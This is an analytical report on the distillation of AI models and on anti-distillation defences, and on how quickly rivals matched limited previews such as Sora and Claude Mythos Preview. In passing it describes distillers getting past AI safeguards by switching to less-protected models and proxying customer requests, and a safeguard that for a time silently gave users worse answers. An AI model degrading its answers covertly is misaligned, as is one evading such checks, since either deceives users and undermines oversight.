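Copying a model's reasoning does not take an enormous amount of data. The Qwen models trained on R1's outputs used about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of the field. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), which tested whether rewriting a model's reasoning makes it worse training material, used two much smaller public collections, OpenThoughts with about 114,000 examples and Bespoke-Stratos with about 17,000. The s1 project used an even smaller set, and researchers now cite it as evidence that a compact model can learn to reason well from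 a teacher.

Developers also copied o1 while its reasoning was hidden. In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 examples in two languages to train a large Qwen model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this work as part of a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

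### Full reasoning, summaries and bare answers

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) isolated the effect of hiding a teacher's reasoning by varying only how much of it each student saw. The students learned to carry out tasks on websites, and the teacher's reasoning came in blocks averaging about 1,000 characters. One student saw all of the reasoning, one saw none, one saw only the first 500 characters of each block, and one saw only the first 250.

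In October 2026, Anthropic published the result of a related test on its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. It compared student models trained on Claude's full reasoning with those trained on summaries, using SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real faults in software projects. The scores appear in 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| What the student saw | Tasks on websites | Software faults |
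|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 41.5% | 80.4% |
| Summarised reasoning | – | 71.8% |
| Reasoning cut off at 500 characters a block | 31.0% | – |
| Reasoning cut off at 250 characters a block | 26.8% | – |
| No reasoning | 33.6% | – |

The students trained without the full reasoning scored about 8 points lower in each test than those trained with it. On the software faults, they had 44% more failures, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between the two models. But both were still useful, so a rival can gain a good deal from just the outputs that labs continue to show.

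Cutting the reasoning short did more harm than removing it, probably because the students learned to stop in mid-thought. This doesn't give a lab a new defence, because a copier can delete the truncated reasoning and still train a student that scores 33.6%. But it suggests that a summary may help a student no more than having no reasoning. In the same web study, a teacher with a larger thinking budget wrote its visible reasoning in a more summarised form, and its student scored only 24.4%. That was not a clean test of summaries, because the teacher's behaviour changed as well as its text.

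What share of the gain from distillation is lost when a lab hides the reasoning depends on how good the student was before it started. If F is the score with full reasoning, H the score with the reasoning hidden and B the score before any distillation, the share lost is:

(F − H) / (F − B)

Neither set of results includes B, the student's score before training. If Anthropic's student began at 40% on the software test, summaries removed about a fifth of the gain. If it began at 60%, they removed about two fifths, and at 70%, more than four fifths. The last figure is most relevant to a strong rival, which has less to gain from copying but may get most of that gain from the reasoning.

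*TraceForge* (2026) reports that earlier work found that training a student model on substitutes for another model's hidden reasoning can improve it more than training on answers alone, and sometimes as much as training on the original reasoning or more. A copier may therefore avoid some or all of the loss from not seeing the original reasoning.

### The copying that labs reported in 2026

A student can learn a lot from fewer than a million examples. In 2026 American labs accused competitors of copying their models, in some cases on a far larger scale. OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a memo that Bloomberg saw and the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google published its own account of the threat early in the year. Anthropic gave the most detail, first in February and then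 in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September:

| Accused lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
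| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

If the figures are right, DeepSeek matched its entire February total about every four hours in July. Alibaba's campaign averaged more than 1.6 million exchanges a day. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already called this campaign the "largest known distillation attack" in June. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used the reasoning of two Claude models to help train three generations of Qwen.

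However, an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic said that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers, so some of their traffic was at least partly for serving customers. The totals show that these labs thought Claude's outputs were worth a lot of trouble and money, but not how much the outputs improved their models.

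Anthropic's evidence comes largely from its own account records, and the company had both commercial and political reasons to publish it. There is independent evidence of the general practice. In one paper that Reuters reviewed, Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. They did this openly and on a smaller scale, and the paper doesn't confirm any of Anthropic's numbers. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. DeepSeek's earlier denial to Nature's referees concerned only whether R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning.

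When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The same official said the US government saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

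Both could be partly right, because a lab needs considerable skill to make good use of 150 million exchanges. DeepSeek's R1-Zero results also show that at least one of the accused labs could build a strong reasoning model by reinforcement learning. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain everything, though it could still explain why the Chinese labs stayed so close afterwards.

### Closing off the reasoning

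OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought was unusual in September 2024. By 2026 Anthropic's API also withheld Claude's raw reasoning from customers, and Anthropic gave distillation as the reason. It tightened the restrictions for its newest models after 31 August 2026. Developers of open-weight models such as R1 still let anyone read the full chain of thought, which limits what the American labs can protect.

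Besides hiding the text, Anthropic reroutes requests that look like distillation. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, when Anthropic's model Fable detects such a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user is told. The post also quotes a passage from Fable's system card, left out of the launch announcement, that describes safeguards on requests related to developing frontier language models. Anthropic added these because it was "concerned about the risks of accelerating the overall pace of AI development". It had given much the same reason in 2023 for not publishing its capabilities research, but the Fable safeguards restricted what paying customers could get from a product already on sale.

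Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) announced that, on early evidence, the company's new measures had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. 许 reports that the company also turned away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, which it said would have brought in meaningful revenue, and that some legitimate developers had to change their software. Anthropic pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so the easiest course for any lab is to do nothing.

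A 99% cut may not be decisive, because copying needs so little data. One per cent of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still be 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples used to train the models distilled from R1. The comparison is rough because much of Alibaba's traffic concerned long programming tasks, many exchanges would be useless for training, and the new measures may have removed the most valuable ones. But Anthropic's research found that distillation could deliver large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, so blocking the last few per cent of exchanges could matter more than blocking the first 90%.

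Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's computer security skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. One lab's restrictions set a copier back only by the gap between the restricted model and the best model it can still copy. For this reason, Anthropic urged other labs to adopt similar defences.

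Keeping a model off the market prevents distillation more reliably. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which was publicly available. Some observers have suspected that preventing distillation was one reason for limiting access to Mythos.

The American government was slower to act than the labs. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that foreign developers could use distillation to release products that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. In September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial scale. But by mid-October the government had not added companies to the Entity List in response, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet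 It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts what American companies may sell to listed companies. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that the labs' own defences might make government action less urgent.

Congress was considering proposals but had not passed a law. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a bill that would have federal officials advise companies on how to defend themselves. In mid-November, when the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had still not passed, Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the act would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by the chairmen of two House committees. The report found that "much of the PRC's apparent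 progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those who extract them.

### From lower scores to lost months

Suppose a rival scores 8.6 points lower on the software test because it had only summaries to copy. If its own research raises its score by 2 points a month, hiding the reasoning delays it by a little over four months. At 5 points a month, the delay is less than two months. None of the experiments measures how fast a rival would improve through its own research, because each one ends once the student model is trained. A real lab would keep working, and it might shift effort from copying to reinforcement learning or better data.

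The students in most of these studies are also much smaller than their teachers, whereas a serious rival trains models of a similar size. A large model can learn more through reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek found when it moved to larger models, so it may need a teacher less. But it can probably also make better use of a good teacher. The experiments with small students don't show which effect is larger.

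The closest thing to a measurement of the delay in months comes from Zhipu, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not by the 26th. One of Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of one or two months. The same source said that a new American rule on chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, could push the launch into 2027.

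That comes from one anonymous source, and the safeguards account for only part of even the shorter delay. Three days before the article appeared, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said performed as well as models three or four times its size. If so, the date when a rival reaches that level of ability may have moved by less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

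## Sora and Claude Mythos Preview: results shown, access limited

A lab can keep a model off the market, so that rivals can't distill it, and still show what it does. OpenAI did this with its video generator Sora in February 2024, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both were limited previews, so rivals learned what was feasible without getting outputs to train on. They should have followed quickly if that knowledge was enough, and slowly if they mostly needed the outputs.

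Neither lab said it was limiting access to avoid speeding up rivals. OpenAI said it wanted safety testers to look for possible harms, and artists and filmmakers to give feedback. Anthropic cited the risk of cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company expected many other models to gain the same skills and wanted to give defenders a head start. A company that expects rivals to match it anyway isn't trying to stop them, so it would be unfair to call either preview a failure because rivals followed.

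### What OpenAI showed of Sora

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published a collection of Sora's clips, some of them a minute long, at a time when the video generators open to the public made clips of a few seconds. It published a technical report on the same day. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) left out the "model and implementation details", which covers such things as the model's size, but it described the method in outline:

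1. One network compresses each video, so that the main model has less data to handle.
2. The compressed video is a block with height, width and duration. OpenAI cut it into "spacetime patches", each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. The patches do the job that tokens do in a language model.
3. The main model is a diffusion transformer. In training it receives patches with random noise added and learns to predict the clean ones. To make a new video, it starts with a grid of pure noise and cleans it up, guided by the user's text. A decoder then turns the result back into pictures.
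4. Few videos come with good descriptions, so OpenAI trained another model to write detailed captions for all of its training videos. OpenAI had developed this technique for its image generator DALL·E 3.

OpenAI also found that training on videos in their original shape, rather than cropped to squares, gave better framing. It showed the same scene generated after increasing amounts of training, and the quality improved markedly as the computing power went up. Rivals could learn from this comparison, as they could from the graphs OpenAI later published for o1, where more computing power would produce better results.

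OpenAI therefore revealed more about how Sora worked than it would about o1 seven months later, but little of it was new. William Peebles, who helped to develop Sora, and Saining Xie had introduced the diffusion transformer for images in 2022. DeepLearning.AI's article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out that researchers had already used transformers and diffusion models separately for video, and that a recent paper had used diffusion transformers for it too. On this account, Sora added proof that diffusion transformers "work well for video". A company choosing between several designs could now commit its computing power to diffusion transformers with much less doubt.

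The clips were a less reliable guide to quality because OpenAI chose them. Shy Kids, a Canadian film group with early access, made a short film with Sora that attracted a lot of attention. One of its members later guessed that the group had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used.

### The video models that arrived before Sora did

OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers on 9 December 2024, 298 days after the preview. By then several other companies had shown or released video models of their own:

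| Model | Developer | First shown in 2024 | Days after Sora's preview | Longest clip advertised | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (preview) | OpenAI | 15 February | 0 | 1 minute | Safety testers, some artists and filmmakers |
| Vidu | Shengshu, with Tsinghua University | 27 April | 72 | 16 seconds | Selected applicants |
| Veo | Google | 14 May | 89 | Over a minute | Selected creators |
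| Kling | Kuaishou | 6 June | 112 | 2 minutes | People on a waiting list in China |
| Dream Machine | Luma | 12 June | 118 | 5 seconds | Anyone |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | 17 June | 123 | 10 seconds | Paying customers, from 1 July |
| Sora (public version) | OpenAI | 9 December | 298 | 20 seconds | Paying ChatGPT users outside most of Europe |

OpenAI announced its model first, but Luma let anyone use its own 180 days before OpenAI opened Sora. It is harder to say when a rival matched Sora, because nobody tested these models on a common exam like the AIME. Advertised clip lengths don't settle it either, because Kuaishou advertised two minutes but its first users could make only five seconds at a time, and OpenAI's public version made much shorter clips than OpenAI had promised in the preview. A reasonable estimate is that the first rivals reached roughly Sora's level three to four months after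 the preview, and Google and Kuaishou are the most likely candidates.

Zhu Jun, Shengshu's chief scientist, said when Vidu came out that Sora was very close to his team's own technical plan, and that this had made the team more determined to continue. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, responded to Sora's preview the same day by posting "game on". But Runway had already announced in December 2023 a long-term research effort on models that simulate the world, and it presented Gen-3 as a step in that effort. Google credited Veo to years of its own research, including WALT, a model that had applied transformers and diffusion to video two months before Sora's preview.

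These statements suggest that Sora made people push harder on work they had already begun. The dates also support this. Collecting and captioning enough video and then training a large model on it takes months, so Vidu and Veo were almost certainly well under way in February. Kuaishou had 112 days, which might be enough for a well-equipped company to change direction but would be very quick for building a model from scratch. It described Kling as a diffusion transformer, like Sora. Kuaishou could have got that idea from the 2022 paper, but in February 2024 OpenAI's report was the best reason to adopt it.

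If OpenAI had not shown Sora until December, someone else would have been first to show video of this kind, probably between late April and early June if Sora did not speed up its rivals, and later if it did. Waiting would therefore have delayed the first showing by more than two months. How much it would have delayed rival models depends mainly on when Kuaishou and Luma would have finished theirs without Sora's example, which outsiders can only guess.

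Limiting access to Sora seems to have barely delayed rivals. Chains of thought are valuable to rivals trying to copy a model because few people write out their reasoning at such length, but real video is plentiful. Good captions were scarce, but OpenAI had explained how to make them. Rivals that wanted generated video for training could get it from Luma's website from 12 June.

OpenAI spent much of its long wait on ordinary product work. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, said in October 2024 that the company still had to improve the model, deal with safety problems such as impersonation, and find enough computing power. In November 2024, some of the artists with early access got around the limits by putting up a public web page that let anyone use Sora. They objected to working as unpaid testers. OpenAI cut off access through the page after about three hours.

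OpenAI ended Sora as a product on 26 April 2026, less than 17 months after its public launch. The preview may have sped up other companies, but it didn't win OpenAI a lasting place in the market.

### What Anthropic showed of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, nineteen days before Sora closed, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that it broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and stood out for its skill with software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* says Anthropic described thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Mythos had also written working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. In one case, without human help, it found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system,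 FreeBSD, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine.

Anthropic also explained how it had used the model. It ran the software in an isolated container, ranked the files by how exposed they were to attack, and asked the model to search them for flaws, test suspected flaws and check its findings. Anyone could try this procedure with another model, but Anthropic did not explain how it had trained Mythos to do the work so well.

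In April, competitors knew that something impressive was possible, but they had no common scale to show how far behind Mythos their own models were. Anthropic later wrote that no public test of exploit writing had been hard enough to measure Mythos, so the company relied on previously unknown flaws. Academic researchers then produced two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access by early May, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, and notes that OpenAI was conspicuously absent. Google builds frontier models that compete directly with Claude, so the preview withheld Mythos's outputs from OpenAI and the Chinese labs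 but not from every rival. Anthropic would probably have noticed, though, if a partner had started collecting outputs in bulk.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic also applies the rerouting it uses against distillation to certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and it isn't capable enough for the dangerous tasks.

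Fable 5's safeguards on questions about building advanced AI at first gave worse answers without telling the user. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the system to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell users in both cases. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reported that somebody apparently got round the other safeguards shortly after the release, and a dispute between Anthropic and the US government followed.

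TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported a suspicion that Anthropic had limited access to Mythos partly to protect itself from distillation. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude only two months before the preview, and it listed distillation among the requests that Fable 5 wouldn't handle. But the fear of cyberattacks was also genuine, since outside testers confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at them. Because both motives called for the same limits, we can't tell from the limits how much each one mattered.

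### How soon others matched it

Anthropic estimated in April that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

The first independent comparison came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI warned that the result may not apply to well-protected companies, because the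 network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run will succeed two or fewer times in ten attempts about 38% of the time. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on a range of shorter hacking puzzles.

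Developing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos in 23 days. The announcement therefore did not give OpenAI this ability, and Anthropic's limits on access did not delay OpenAI. Both companies seem to have been developing the same ability at about the same time, and Anthropic overestimated its lead even though it knew the field as well as anyone.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks Anthropic's lead was bigger than AISI's test suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 security tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and attributed early reports of a near tie to tests that were too easy to separate two very strong models. OpenAI later closed this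 gap with GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media UK. GPT-5.6 was out by mid-August at the latest, so OpenAI took a little over four months at most to catch up.

Anthropic also kept improving Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. So a rival that matched the April version of Mythos had not necessarily caught up with Anthropic.

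Models with downloadable weights took longer:

| Date of the result, 2026 | Days after Mythos Preview | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts |
| 23 July | 107 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Finished it in 1 of 10; no exploit giving full control in 41 tasks |
| 14 August | 129 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on ExploitBench in Zhipu's comparison |
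| Late August | About 143 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Anyone could download the weights |

Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 had looked like a match in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it performed on par with leading American models in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Zhipu had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but did not prove it. An article in Lawfare that month argued that progress in open models had already made restrictions like Anthropic's pointless.

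Harder tests showed that this was premature. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Mythos had already outperformed both Opus models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, also found a wide gap. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones once, so that test alone would have made it seem much closer to the American models.

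The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. AISI and CAISI did not say this, but it is plausible. Someone who distills a model can learn only from its outputs, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both blocked their models from helping with most advanced hacking. If The Decoder is right, limiting outputs delayed the labs that relied on copying, although it did not slow OpenAI.

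Zhipu then closed much of the gap in two months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in a similar way. Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling Claude that summer, but also reported that Zhipu had given up on copying Fable's security skills. GLM-5.3 therefore probably gained more from practice than from copying Anthropic's best model.

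Experts disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Lee and Barry (2026) rated it lower in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a lag of that length would put it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic had shown Mythos. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

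The difference may not matter much in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Writing such exploits had been Mythos's distinguishing skill in April, but by autumn anyone with enough hardware could run a model that did it well enough to be dangerous.

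Zhipu also copied the limited preview itself. It published GLM-5.3's scores, gave access to selected security partners, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the permanent controls at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

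### What small models could already do

Fort's article gives reason to doubt that the limits on Mythos kept much from anyone. He founded AISLE, a security firm that has used AI to find flaws in widely used software since mid-2025. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE had extracted the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic showcased and given it to small, cheap models.

All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because finding it requires careful reasoning about what happens when very large numbers overflow. One small open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, solved the whole problem in one attempt. Another, Qwen3 32B, assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged" frontier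 and concludes that a company's advantage lies more in the system it builds around a model than in the model itself.

AISLE had made the task much easier than the one Mythos faced. The small models did not have to search hundreds of thousands of files, because AISLE showed them the faulty function, often with a hint about what to consider. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, made this its main objection. Fort had acknowledged the point and called the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone. But AISLE gave the models no tools and did not let them run code, both of which would have helped them.

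A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this check with more models and published the results. Six models examined the repaired code three times each, and 12 of their 18 answers were false alarms. A model that flags code this often will find every flaw, but somebody has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. If one function in a thousand were faulty, a security team would have to examine about 670 reports at that rate to find the one real flaw. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a 5% rate would mean about 50 wasted investigations.

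AISLE answered part of the criticism with a second experiment, reported in *System Over Model*. Its researchers ran a simple program that sends a whole codebase to a small model piece by piece. The program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing to the right function. The researchers also found new flaws in FreeBSD that its maintainers confirmed. Those confirmed flaws are good evidence, even though AISLE knew in advance that FreeBSD was worth searching and has a commercial interest in concluding that systems matter more than models.

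The small models fell short at writing exploits. The attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time. Mythos split the attack across 15 requests. When AISLE described the problem to the small models, none proposed this, though several proposed other workarounds, which AISLE did not test.

In April 2026 anyone could already use small models to look for flaws, and limiting access to Mythos couldn't prevent that. The announcement probably drew more people to the idea, because Anthropic showed that decades-old flaws could still be found and explained how it had organised the search. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. But Mythos does seem to have been better at writing exploits than anything the public could use, so limiting access to it withheld a capability that the public didn't have.

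### The two previews compared

| | Sora | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First to announce | OpenAI, 15 February 2024 | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 |
| First rival at about the same level | Google or Kuaishou, after 3 to 4 months | OpenAI, after 23 days for network attacks and at most about 4 months for exploits |
| First to serve the general public | Luma, with shorter clips | OpenAI, with strict limits on hacking |
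| Developer's own general release | After 298 days | After 63 days, as Fable 5 |
| First version anyone could use for hacking without vetting | – | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, after about 143 days |

In both cases the company that announced first was not the first to serve the general public. By early May, OpenAI had public versions of its models with strict guardrails and offered vetted defenders less restricted ones, while Anthropic was still choosing Mythos's users one organisation at a time. This was partly because the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cited.

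Neither lab published its full training recipe, but neither would have done so with an ordinary release. Limiting access also kept rivals from collecting outputs in bulk and probing the models themselves. This hardly mattered for Sora, because video developers had plenty of other material to learn from. It probably mattered more for Mythos, because its exploits were rare and hard to produce, but only for labs that would otherwise have copied them.

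Anthropic's limits gained time for defenders, which was their stated purpose. Had Anthropic released Mythos on 7 April without safeguards, attackers could have used it that day. Instead they had to wait until late August for an open model of roughly similar ability, unless they got round the safeguards on a closed one. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The attackers' 143-day wait doesn't count as a delay to the rival-arrival date, because Zhipu might have finished GLM-5.3 on the same day without Anthropic's limits.

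If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos until June, OpenAI would still have had GPT-5.5, and AISI's report on it would have shown the public a model that could take over a simulated company network. Anthropic's announcement therefore revealed that skill only 23 days earlier. Silence might have done more to slow companies that were further behind. SC Media UK reported that the founder of the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology called its new system "China's version of Mythos", and that Japan's Sakana AI advertised its own as standing "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Zhipu's sudden improvement was in the skill Anthropic had advertised, and came two months after a model that was mediocre at it. But GPT-5.5 had shown the same skill by then, so Zhipu might have chosen that target even without hearing of Mythos.

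## How long rivals take to match a leading model

If the developer of Mythos had kept quiet about the model's skill at network attacks, that skill would have stayed hidden for only about 23 days, because OpenAI was so close behind. A lab that stays silent can delay the first demonstration of a capability only until another lab reaches it independently and shows its own result, so the delay lasts about as long as the lab's lead.

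Several groups have measured how long rivals take to match a leading model. Their figures give a rough limit on what withholding demonstrations can achieve, but they are misleading because the leaders in that period mostly did show what their models could do.

### What a measured gap leaves out

In the invented example, Lab A's rival would finish in October after seeing A's June result, or in January without it. If A shows its result, an outsider measures a gap of four months and may conclude that silence could have delayed the first showing by four months at most. The right answer is seven:

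limit on the first-showing delay = measured gap + time the demonstration saved the rival

How much rivals learn from a demonstration cannot be worked out from data on gaps. If they learn nothing, the measured gap is the limit, but the limit could be several times longer if they learn a lot.

Release dates introduce other errors. Counting from GPT-4's release, for example, leaves out the roughly eight months when OpenAI already had the model. But rivals also hold back finished models, and one that sees a chance to be first may release early, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. That would make the limit shorter than the measured gap suggests.

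The leader's secret also lasts less time when there are more rivals. Suppose each rival would need 12 months on average without any hints, with the same chance of success every month. The secret would last an average of 12 months with one rival, four months with three, and two months with six, because it ends when the first rival succeeds and says so. This calculation assumes that the rivals' chances are independent. Labs that share ideas and staff tend to run into the same dead ends, so the calculation overstates how quickly one of six rivals would succeed.

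### The gap to models anyone can download

Most published estimates compare the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with the best open-weight ones. A leading closed lab's nearest rival is usually another closed lab, so this isn't quite the gap that limits how long withholding a demonstration can make a difference. It is still a useful upper bound, because by the time an open-weight model matches the leader, a closed lab has often done so already.

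Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model in the world. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, it measured the lag by finding the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

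"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model can meet it while probably being somewhat worse than the older leader. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random re-samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

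Even with the scores settled, the lag depends on which older model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release and more than eight if measured from GPT-5's.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Most of the flagship releases he listed were two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

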